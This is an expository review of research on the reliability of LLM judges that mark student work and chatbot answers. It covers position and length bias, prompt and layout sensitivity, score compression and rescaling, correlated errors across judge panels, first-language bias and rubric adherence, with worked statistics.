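The usual fix is to run the judge in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts match. This doubles the number of judge calls, and for MiniMax-M2.7 it would leave about one in seven LLMBar comparisons without a winner. It also doesn't catch errors the judge makes in both orders. Randomising the order needs no extra calls and is fair on average over many comparisons, but it doesn't help a pupil whose grade depends on one of them.

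Order effects are easy to confuse with other preferences. GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks. Yagubyan reports this as a bias towards the first position, but acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own style, because it had also written all the A answers.

To test for length effects, Yang and colleagues added a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers. Their measure of bias towards the padded text was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length is harder to standardise than order, because cutting two answers to the same size can remove something that deserved a mark. A padding test can at least show how much length affects a particular judge.

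### Layout, paraphrase and RAND's test harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from RAND, an American research organisation, that lets developers run many of these checks together. The tool takes a benchmark and a judge, generates altered copies of the work and counts how often the judge returns the expected verdict. The verdict should stay the same when the tool changes blank lines, spaces within lines or indentation, paraphrases the text, makes it longer or shorter, or submits an exact duplicate. Other tests check whether the judge detects a real change. One rewrites a response so that the correct label reverses, and another generates new essays aimed at each point on the marking scale.

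Dev and colleagues tried the harness on four benchmarks with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which newer models have since overtaken. PERSUADE contains school essays marked from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges give yes/no labels on the safety of AI responses. AgentHarm contains transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. On that benchmark, the team used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning had often conflicted with its score.

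| Test | PERSUADE (marks 1–6) | HarmBench (yes/no) | FORTRESS (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changes (average of three) | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Correct label reversed | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

(Share of verdicts that match the expected one, averaged over the four judges.)

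The judges did worse on the six-point marks in PERSUADE than on the yes/no labels in HarmBench and FORTRESS. Their averages across all tests ranged from 37% to 53% on PERSUADE, 61% to 74% on HarmBench and 63% to 79% on FORTRESS. Part of the gap arises because random guessing matches one label in two but only one mark in six, and because a judge that misses an essay's mark by one point gets no credit.

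Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. The match rates support this on PERSUADE and HarmBench, but FORTRESS shows the reverse. The PERSUADE result is weaker than it looks, because the harness compares each verdict with the expected label rather than with the judge's own verdict on the original, and so counts ordinary marking errors as instability. The judges matched the expected mark on only 37.5% of unaltered essays, fewer than after the layout changes, so the match rates don't show that layout did any harm. The average errors on PERSUADE are mixed. Paraphrased essays had an average error of 0.95 marks, more than in two of the three layout tests (0.50 and 0.68) and less than in the third (1.30), which appears to be the one that changed blank lines. HarmBench gives better evidence of a layout effect, with a match rate of 56% after layout changes and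 68% on duplicates.

All of these results come from ten items from each of these three benchmarks and sixteen from AgentHarm. On a ten-item test, one essay changes a judge's score by ten percentage points. Dev and colleagues also suggest that natural errors such as typos are more likely to disrupt judges than changes in meaning are. Their experiment does not establish this, since the layout tests left every word intact.

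FORTRESS also shows why the companion test matters. The judges gave the expected label to 83% of exact duplicates, but to only 50% of the responses rewritten to reverse that label, which is what random guessing would achieve on a yes/no label.

The study also reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 with the expected marks on PERSUADE, but only in the test with newly generated essays. In that test, the judges matched the exact mark 58–77% of the time, and most misses were small. Correlation can be high even when many marks don't match exactly. Suppose six essays deserve 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a judge gives them 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6. The judge is exactly right on half of them, but the correlation is 0.96, because each miss is only one mark and the essays cover the whole scale. On the ten paraphrased essays, the correlation was only 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

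A few lines of code can normalise layout by removing repeated spaces, blank lines and indentation before the judge receives the work. This reliably removes those differences but does not address paraphrase, and it can delete something that matters, such as indentation in Python code or paragraph breaks in an essay marked for structure. Preparing handwritten work for the judge can also lose content. Schaus and Ronval cropped each answer from a fixed box on the exam paper, so the judge never received work that a candidate had continued in the margin.

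### Marking a whole class in one conversation

When a teacher pastes one script after another into the same chat, the earlier scripts and grades become part of the judge's input. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested the effect of this on reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 reports under three conditions: each report in a fresh session, all in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and all in one conversation in reverse order. They ran each condition three times and averaged the grades.

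Both running conversations produced a different distribution of grades from the fresh sessions (p < 0.001), though this test doesn't measure the size of the shift. The ranking of students changed too. The intraclass correlation between the fresh sessions and the alphabetical conversation was 0.37, whereas separate fresh runs on the full set of 180 reports had agreed with one another at 0.67 or better, even without averaging. The two conversations did not differ detectably in their overall grades, but they agreed on the ranking only at 0.53, so the order in which the reports were graded could affect a student's result.

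Zhou and colleagues argue that the conversation history also made the grades agree less with human judgement, but the evidence is thin. The fresh sessions placed 42% of the reports with low human grades in their bottom fifth, compared with 33% and 25% for the two conversations. Those percentages probably correspond to five, four and three reports out of 12, and each report had only one human grader.

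Marking every script in a fresh session with the same instructions prevents one student's work from influencing another's mark, but it doesn't make the judge repeatable. Marks from a second model, GPT-oss-120b, agreed poorly between runs (an intraclass correlation below 0.50) even with fresh sessions and a temperature of 0. A fresh session also discards useful decisions. If a teacher decides how to treat an unusual answer halfway through the pile, they have to add the decision to the rubric and have the earlier scripts marked again.

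### When the provider changes the model

The same prompt can give the same essay a different mark after the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average mark shifted in all five pairs, by 19 to 133 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than its predecessor. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups could mistake the lower marks for a steep fall in standards.

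Schools and developers can reduce this risk by fixing the exact model version, as long as the provider keeps it available. One provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 in the middle of Sunkavalli's study. Some model names are aliases that a provider can point to a different model. Schools and developers can also keep a set of anchor essays and mark them again after any change. With 20 essays, this check had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. Recalibrating each version against 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, which makes the new marks comparable with the old ones. But according to Sunkavalli, it leaves each judge's disagreements about individual essays in place.

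### Separating an unstable judge from real differences in quality

Small changes to the judge's instructions can matter as well. When Yagubyan replaced the prompt with another of the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A table of marks from several prompts mixes such effects with real differences between the pieces of work. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate them with an extension of the Rasch model to ordered marks. Item response theory is the family of statistical models to which the Rasch model belongs. The method works as follows:

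1. Write four versions of the judging prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Unlike the "strict grader" sentences, these edits are meant to preserve the instructions.
2. Have the judge mark every piece of work with all four versions at temperature 0.
3. Fit a graded response model to the marks:

   P(mark ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the quality of piece j, β_pk is the quality at which work has an even chance of getting a mark of at least k with prompt version p, and α_p is how sharply that version separates better work from worse. The fourth step is to compare the fitted values. Each piece has one θ for all four prompts, so shifts between prompts can only appear in α and β. Differences between pieces that persist across the prompts appear in θ.

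For example, when α = 1, a piece with θ = 0.5 has a 50% chance of getting at least a 4 if the threshold for a 4 is 0.5. If a reworded prompt raises the threshold to 1.5, the chance falls to 27%, although the quality estimate is the same.

Choi and colleagues then apply two thresholds. Marginal reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between pieces rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and it should be at least 0.70. Prompt consistency, C_V, is based on the spread of estimated quality among pieces that received the same mark. It measures how much this spread varies between prompts, relative to its average, and should be at most 0.10. A judge with a good ρ but a poor C_V is sensitive to prompt wording. A low ρ means the judge cannot separate the pieces well with that criterion and scale.

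None of the seven judges passed on all 20 criteria, which covered summaries, dialogue, chatbot answers and images. GPT-4o passed on three of the four criteria for summaries. On images, the judges had ρ values from 0.80 to 0.96 but C_V values from 0.16 to 1.32, so image marks from different prompts should not be mixed.

The diagnosis also helps identify what to fix. For judgments of dialogue naturalness, more detailed instructions with step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's C_V from 0.28 to 0.01 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.11 to 0.47. Replacing the three-point scale with a five-point one raised GPT-4o's ρ from 0.57 to 0.95, but a seven-point scale brought no consistent further gain.

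C_V can miss a uniform shift in marks. If a reworded prompt lowers every mark by exactly one point, and no mark reaches the bottom of the scale, the same pieces still share a mark. C_V is then zero, and the change shows only in the thresholds.

Choi and colleagues vary the prompt but not the work, which is a more basic limit. They describe θ as genuine quality, but the model estimates it from the judge's own marks. If a judge overmarks long essays with all four prompts, the model will give those essays a higher θ. Detecting that error requires changing the length of the essays or comparing the marks with an outside standard.

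## Errors in one direction: compressed marks, leniency and reward for polished language

LLM judges often make three kinds of systematic error when they mark students' work. Leniency means giving higher marks than the work deserves, and its opposite is severity. Score compression draws marks towards the middle, so the judge overmarks weak work and undermarks strong work. Reliance on the wrong evidence means basing marks on something the mark scheme does not reward, such as polished sentences in an essay marked for its argument.

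One equation covers all three:

mark = M + a + b(q − M) + cf + random error

Here q is the mark the work deserves, M is the class average of q, and f measures an irrelevant feature, such as sentence length, relative to its class average. An accurate judge has a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. A lenient judge has a > 0, one that compresses marks has b < 1, and one that rewards the feature has c > 0.

Suppose the class average is 62 and a judge has a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0. An essay that deserves 42 gets 62 + 2 + 0.5 × (−20) = 54, and one that deserves 82 gets 74. Because a, b and c don't change between runs, the two essays' average marks over a hundred runs will still be close to 54 and 74.

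### 761 assignments from three universities

The most thorough evidence comes from *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), which covers 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. Staff had already marked the work as part of the students' degrees, on the usual UK scale of 0 to 100, where 70 or more earns a First. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked it without seeing any marked examples.

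The team used 153 assignments to choose prompts and kept the other 608 for the test. It wrote 27 prompts, covering every combination of three choices:

- **Rubric:** none, a short version with grade boundaries, or the full text.
- **Help with the scale:** none, the university's usual distribution of marks, or that distribution plus an instruction to counter compression.
- **Procedure:** mark directly, mark criterion by criterion, or pick a degree class and then a mark within it.

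Each model marked the test assignments with the prompt that had given it the lowest error on the first 153. The team also combined the three models' marks in four ways, including a plain average and an average weighted by past accuracy.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test assignments | 106 | 138 | 364 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of human marks | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
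| Best kappa, single model | 0.609 | 0.409 | 0.334 |
| Best kappa, models combined | 0.616 | 0.420 | 0.345 |
| Mean absolute error, weighted average | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Same degree class as human, weighted average | 63% | 53% | 35% |

(Kappa is quadratic weighted kappa.)

Manchester Met had the lowest kappa even though it had the widest spread of marks, which normally raises kappa. Its average error was 3.1 marks higher than Cambridge's, and its mix of grades explains only 0.4 of those marks. Even on work that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

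Corsi and colleagues conclude that the ability of current models to evaluate work doesn't transfer between settings. Their data can't fully establish this, because each assignment had only one agreed human mark. If staff at Manchester Met marked less consistently than staff in other settings, any judge would agree with them less, including another human. Such a difference is plausible, since earlier studies of UK psychology marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two human markers. Whatever the cause, a university can't rely on a kappa measured elsewhere.

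The effect of the prompt depended on the model. Across the 27 prompts, Gemini's root-mean-square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The full rubric increased Gemini's error by 1.26 marks on average and helped no model. Supplying the usual distribution of marks reduced the error by about half a mark for Claude and Gemini. The instruction to counter compression helped no model, and it lowered Claude's and GPT's marks, which were already too low on average.

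All three models compressed the scale at all three universities. The spread of their marks was between 46% and 83% of the human spread. When staff had marked two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart on average. Work that staff had marked below 50 got 11.6 marks too many, and Firsts got 11.9 too few.

Part of this gap would appear with any second marker, because human marks contain random error, and the highest and lowest marks tend to contain the most. If two equally good human markers have a correlation of 0.7, work that one marks 20 above the average will get only about 14 above it from the other. Dividing the judge's slope by the correlation between human markers corrects for this. The models' combined marks had a slope of 0.27, and dividing by the published correlations gives a corrected slope, b, of between 0.29 and 0.57. The compression is therefore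 real, but the raw errors at the extremes make it look larger than it is.

The models also made nearly the same errors when they marked the same work again. They marked 165 assignments five times each, and the intraclass correlation between runs was at least 0.968 for every model.

### Do models mark higher than humans?

*AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*, an August 2026 news story in Times Higher Education, suggests that leniency is the general rule. It describes another study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), in which two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. Each version marked under four conditions: with only the rubric, with the rubric and all the essays in one conversation, with human marks added as guidance, and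 with both human marks and written feedback added.

The human marks averaged 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations of model and condition gave a higher average, although one of those differences was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.1's average was 7.3 marks above the human average when it marked all the essays in one conversation, but 3.6 marks below it with the rubric alone. In the three-university study, every model's average was below the human average at every university, by 0.8 to 4.2 marks. Whether a judge is lenient or severe therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the work, so a school has to measure it.

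Compression was much more consistent, appearing in all eight combinations. The statistical model in Kay and colleagues predicts that ChatGPT will add about 16 marks to an essay that a human marked at 50 and take about 13 off one marked at 80. The resulting marks are about 66 and 67, so a 30-mark gap almost disappears. The size of the effect is uncertain because each essay had only one human marker. The team also chose essays to cover a wide range of human marks, which widens the spread of human marks more than that of machine marks.

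The overall marks also hid larger errors on individual criteria. GPT-4o gave 16.1 marks too many for content in one condition and 8 too few for presentation in another. For individual essays, the overall mark ranged from 24 marks too low to 21 too high.

### Rescaling compressed marks

The obvious repair for compression is to stretch the judge's marks until they have the same average and spread as human marks:

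new mark = human average + (human spread ÷ judge's spread) × (machine mark − judge's average)

Suppose human marks average 62 with a spread of 10, and the judge's marks average 64 with a spread of 5. Rescaling the judge's marks to match the human average and spread changes a mark of 54 to 62 + (10 ÷ 5) × (54 − 64) = 42, and a mark of 74 to 82.

If both sets of marks follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 50, the human markers fail about 115 students in 1,000, while the judge fails about three. After rescaling, the judge also fails about 115, but they may not be the same students. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so if the judge ranked a good essay below a poor one, it stays there. Rescaling also doubles every gap between marks, including those caused by the judge's mistakes.

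It is therefore worth asking when stretching reduces the average error. Let k be the judge's spread divided by the human spread, s the human spread, and r the correlation between the two sets of marks. Correcting only the average leaves a mean squared error of s²(1 + k² − 2rk), while full rescaling leaves 2s²(1 − r). Full rescaling is better only if

r > (1 + k) / 2

In the example, k is 0.5, so the correlation has to exceed 0.75.

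The correlations at the three universities were too low for stretching to reduce the error. At Cambridge, Corsi and colleagues had to stretch the weighted average of the models' marks by a factor of 2.11. By the formula, that would need a correlation of about 0.74 to reduce the error, and the actual rank correlation was 0.68. At Manchester Met, the factor was 1.91, the required correlation about 0.76 and the actual rank correlation 0.39. At Nottingham, the factor was 1.42, the required correlation about 0.85 and the actual rank correlation 0.48.

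Rescaling the marks to spread them out made them less accurate on average. For Claude, adding 3.9 marks to everything raised kappa from 0.393 to 0.459 and cut the average error from 7.39 marks to 6.71. Rescaling raised kappa further, to 0.491, but increased the average error to 7.58. Anyone who looked only at kappa would therefore choose rescaling, even though it gave less accurate marks on average than no correction.

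The same arithmetic suggests one reason compression is hard to remove. A judge that can't reliably tell good essays from bad ones will make smaller errors on average if it stays near the middle. If r is 0.4 in the example above, the best linear estimate of the human mark behind a machine mark of 54 is 62 + 0.4 × 2 × (−10) = 54, whereas rescaling gives 42. Rescaling makes sense when the distribution matters, as when a school compares pass rates between years, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular student has failed.

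### Why nine judges can count as two

Another common proposal is to average the marks of several models, much as universities use second markers. This helps only if the models make different errors. If n judges have errors of the same size, and r is now the correlation between the errors of any two judges, then averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

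independent judges would. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 therefore count as 9 ÷ 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is about 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations on four tests for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. For these three tests, 100 people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the correct choice comes from a fixed answer key.

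| | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel never did noticeably better than its best member. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires the correct answers. But weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, which also requires the correct answers, barely improved the panel.

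Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than independent errors would predict. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict can be one that a minority of the human annotators chose. Ambiguity doesn't explain the result on RewardBench, which had the highest error correlation of the four datasets.

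Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between their errors. Pairs from the same company had correlations of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

Essay marking seems to have the same problem. In the three-university study, none of the four ways of combining the models reliably beat the best single model. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.78 after the team controlled for the human mark, which would make three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. However, the study counts any difference from a single human mark as an error, so if a tired marker gives a good essay 55, all three models will appear to overmark it. Kohli's tests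 are less exposed to this problem because each label in the first three tests came from 100 people.

Averaging the models' marks was still useful in practice, because the best model differed between universities and the average came close to it without anyone having to identify it in advance. But if every member of a panel has a b of 0.3, so does their average. Adding a second marker whose errors differ helps more than adding several similar ones. Two models with an error correlation of 0.76 are equivalent to 1.14 independent judges, whereas a model and a person with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 1.67.

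### Polished language

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, covering vocabulary, readability, sentence structure, cohesion, writing errors and length. They reduced these to six broader measures, which, together with the student's university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1% of the variation in human marks.

Two statistical effects widen this difference. Averaging the models' marks removes some unexplained variation, but the figure for each model alone was still 32.0% to 36.5%. Random error in the human marks also makes them harder to predict. Correcting for this error by dividing 11.1% by 0.47, the lowest published correlation between markers, gives about 24%, still below the figure for any model. So the machine marks probably do depend more on the surface of the writing.

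Rich vocabulary and long, information-dense writing went with higher marks from both humans and models, and much of the difference between them was in how strongly. But the measure of sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' marks and had no detectable relation to the human ones. If a psychology assignment is meant to test understanding of psychology, extra marks for sentence style make the result less valid, even if they don't lower overall agreement with humans.

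The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the models rewarded the sentences themselves. Students who write in a certain style may also argue better in ways that the human markers missed. A stronger test would be to rewrite the assignments in plainer sentences without changing the content and see whether the marks fall. The pattern also varied by university. Machine marks were more strongly linked than human marks to 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Met, but to only 14 at Nottingham.

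Judges can also fail to distinguish between different qualities. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, examined New Zealand's essay scorer. Human marks for content, language and structure correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.60, while the scorer's marks correlated at 0.81 to 0.83. Random error in the human marks explains some of this difference. The rest may arise because the scorer's three marks largely reflect one general estimate of quality. If so, a pupil with good ideas but clumsy sentences would get too little credit for the ideas.

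### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Comparative judgement avoids two of the three errors. If a judge picks whichever of two essays it would have given the higher mark, its choice depends on

b(q₁ − q₂) + c(f₁ − f₂) + random error

When a judge's marks are used to compare two essays, leniency cancels out because it adds the same amount to both. Compression shrinks the difference in quality but doesn't reverse it. Credit for the wrong evidence, such as polished language, doesn't cancel out, and compression makes it more harmful. If compression halves differences in quality (b = 0.5), an essay that is better by 5 marks leads by only 2.5, and the weaker essay wins if the judge gives it 3 more marks for polish than the better one.

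No More Marking, the company that uses AI judges alongside teachers, first tried having AI models mark work in the ordinary way. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* reports that the models sometimes did well on overall figures but made large, inexplicable errors on individual pieces. The company's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports that their marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' results on another assessment, compared with over 0.7 for human comparative judgement. When the company switched to comparisons, it found much higher correlations for the AI judges too.

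No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* has the largest data set, with about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. The AI judges agreed with 83% of 133,983 decisions by teachers. Half of the disagreements involved pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale from roughly 300 to 700, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. The company attributes all the really big disagreements to human error, such as a teacher marking down a good piece for poor handwriting. This is good evidence that the judges rarely make gross mistakes on school writing, though the company reviewed the disagreements itself.

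Some compression may remain even here. In a Year 3 writing assessment, almost half the schools chose AI judges. Both groups of schools averaged 493, but the spread of scores was 39 with AI judges and 46 without. The schools were not a random sample, and random error in human judgements can also widen the spread, so the AI judges may not have compressed the scores.

Reliance on the wrong evidence is harder to rule out. Christodoulou and Wheadon argue that the AI judges measure real writing ability because pupils' scores rise with age along the curve expected from earlier research, and because scores from one session predict scores in the next. But a judge that only counted words could do well on both tests, since older children usually write more and pupils who write a lot tend to keep doing so. Agreement with teachers' decisions is better evidence, and it fell to 77% in the company's first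 national history assessment, where subject content matters as well as writing. The judges may give too much weight to the writing, or history essays may simply be harder to compare. A human baseline for history would help to show which.

The distinction matters because teachers respond to what an assessment rewards. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that if an AI judge rewards only long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach pupils to be long-winded. They have looked for ways to game their own judges but have found no systematic way to do it.

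### What an average agreement figure hides

High overall agreement with human markers can hide a judge's failure on one part of the scale. In the New Zealand review, human markers gave 912 essays the top mark of 4 for content on one task. The scorer gave a 4 to only 52 of them, or about 6%, yet it matched the human mark exactly on 76% of all essays and was within one mark on 99.7%. Dong and colleagues note that the sample was mainly essays near the pass boundary and so doesn't show that the scorer can't give top marks. Some of the human 4s may also have been generous. Even so, a school that saw only the two agreement figures wouldn't know that the scorer almost never gave the top mark for content on this task.

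An average can also hide differences between groups of students. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 model, fine-tuned on 480 marked essays, on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL test of English. The essays came equally from speakers of 11 first languages, and human raters had placed each one in a low, medium or high band. The model chose the same band 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.702. The results for German and Japanese speakers show what lies behind those averages:

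| | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| All essays in the correct band | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| High essays that the model placed in the medium band | 14.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium essays that the model placed in a wrong band | 36.4% | 8.1% |
| Model's score relative to others in the same human band, in standard deviations | +0.55 | −0.34 |

Overall agreement was slightly better for Japanese speakers, but the model placed almost half of their best essays too low. Korean speakers also had an offset of −0.34, while French speakers had one of +0.32. The make-up of the training essays doesn't explain these differences. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number (56 and 52), but their offsets had opposite signs.

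Gayed offers two explanations. The model may be biased, penalising features of writing that are linked to a first language but irrelevant to the quality of the writing. Or the German speakers' essays in each band may have been better, because each band covers a range of scores. The data fit the second explanation well. Human raters put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of Japanese speakers', and across the 11 languages the share of essays in the high band has a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the offsets. A group with more essays in the high band probably also has stronger essays within each band. This doesn't rule out bias, since features linked to a first language could follow the same ranking. Separating the two explanations would require the raters' original scores, which the public data set leaves out.

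Marking errors on US school essays also differ by the writer's first language. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o mark essays on a scale from 1 to 6 and, in separate sessions, guess whether each writer was a native English speaker. The average error was 0.21 marks larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers among writers whose background GPT-4o guessed correctly, and 0.04 marks smaller among the rest. Differences by gender were small.

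These results don't show that recognising a student's background causes the larger errors. GPT-4o is most likely to identify a non-native writer when the essay contains many signs of a second language, and those signs could affect the mark directly. If so, hiding the student's name or telling the judge to ignore their background would not solve the problem. Only 561 of the 5,592 essays came from non-native speakers, so even a large error on their work would have little effect on an overall average.

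The New Zealand scorer did better on this test. It matched human marks exactly on 80.0% of rubric scores for boys and 79.3% for girls, and on 73.9% for Māori students and 74.4% for non-Māori students. Kappa was lower for girls (0.674, against 0.739 for boys), which may reflect a narrower range of marks. In every group, the scorer's average differed from the human average by less than 0.1 on a four-point scale. Dong and colleagues found no evidence of demographic bias, but they compared the scorer only with human marks. The scorer learned from marks like these, so any bias that the human markers shared would appear in both sets and go undetected.

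## Applying a rubric: whether the verdict follows from the criteria

A rubric ties a mark to stated requirements, so a pupil who loses two marks should be able to find out which two. An LLM judge can break that tie in three ways. It can get a single criterion wrong, combine its criterion verdicts into the wrong total, or return a score that its own written reasons don't support. Mira's answer to the train question, which deserves two marks out of three because she wrote 240 ÷ 3 = 70, shows the difference:

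| Error | What the judge returns for Mira |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Distance met, time met, final answer met; total 3 |
| Aggregation | Distance met, time met, final answer not met; total 1 |
| Reason and score | "The division is wrong, as 240 ÷ 3 is 80"; total 3 |

A correct total can hide such errors. Tom deserves one mark, for his final answer. A judge that marks his final answer wrong but credits him with a total distance he never wrote down also gives him one mark, but its feedback is wrong on both criteria. Agreement can also look much better on totals than on individual criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean writing, readers' totals had an intraclass correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing.

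### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) offer two diagnostics for judges that score several criteria and then give an overall verdict. They tried the diagnostics on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict. Each criterion and the verdict use the same five-step scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

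The diagnostic they call schematic adherence measures how well the judge's criterion scores predict its overall verdict. It fits a regression:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

Here o is the overall verdict, the f's are the five criterion scores, and the β's are whatever weights fit the judge's verdicts best. The share of the verdict that the criteria explain is then

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

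where ô is the verdict the regression predicts and ō is the average verdict. Feuer and colleagues also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, and keep the higher R².

| Judge | Share of the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
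| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These are all old models, but the test applies to any judge. A low R² shows that no single set of weights reproduces the judge's verdicts from its own criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges deviate from their rubric, but a low R² does not support so strong a claim, because their prompt told the judge to think about how to weight the criteria for each task. A judge that follows this instruction can still have a low R². Suppose it bases each verdict on the one criterion that matters most for the question. If the five criteria vary equally and independently, and each decides the verdict equally often, the regression gives each a weight of 0.2 and leaves 80% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained.

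Failed score extraction also makes the result harder to interpret. When the code couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened for about 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the two set-ups behind its figures in the table, and for under 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. If a tie is recorded for the criteria but not for the overall verdict, the verdict appears not to follow from the criteria, even if the judge's reasoning was sound.

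A high R² is also weak evidence that the verdict follows from the criteria, because the regression fits the weights to the verdicts instead of taking them from the rubric. A judge that based every verdict only on its style score would get an R² of 1, and so would one that formed an overall impression and then filled in the criterion scores to match. For an exam with fixed marks, a simpler and stricter test is to add up the judge's criterion marks and compare the sum with the total it reported.

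The other diagnostic, psychometric validity, tests whether the criteria measure different things. It averages three quantities: how consistent each criterion's scores are across questions, how far each criterion has an underlying factor of its own, and how weakly the criteria correlate with one another. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. The judges may have been scoring one general impression five times, as New Zealand's essay scorer seems to. But the correlations could also arise because good chatbots tend to be better at several things at once, and only human scores on the same answers could distinguish between these explanations.

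If the criteria in the example above had correlations of 0.93 instead of zero, changing the weights from question to question would leave only about 6% unexplained. So if the correlations are that high for individual comparisons, and not just for scores averaged over many questions, re-weighting can't account for most of the unexplained share, and noise or failed extraction is a more likely cause.

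### Disputed criteria

Most work on judges tests the overall verdict. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, test one criterion at a time. The judge receives an instruction, a chatbot's response and a single requirement, such as a word limit or a topic to avoid, and decides whether the response meets it. The benchmark has 3,486 of these decisions, built as follows:

1. Four models marked whole checklists, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
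2. The models re-examined the disputed criteria individually. Those on which they now agreed became the easy set (2,034).
3. For the rest, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the four models' reasons. Criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set (1,452).

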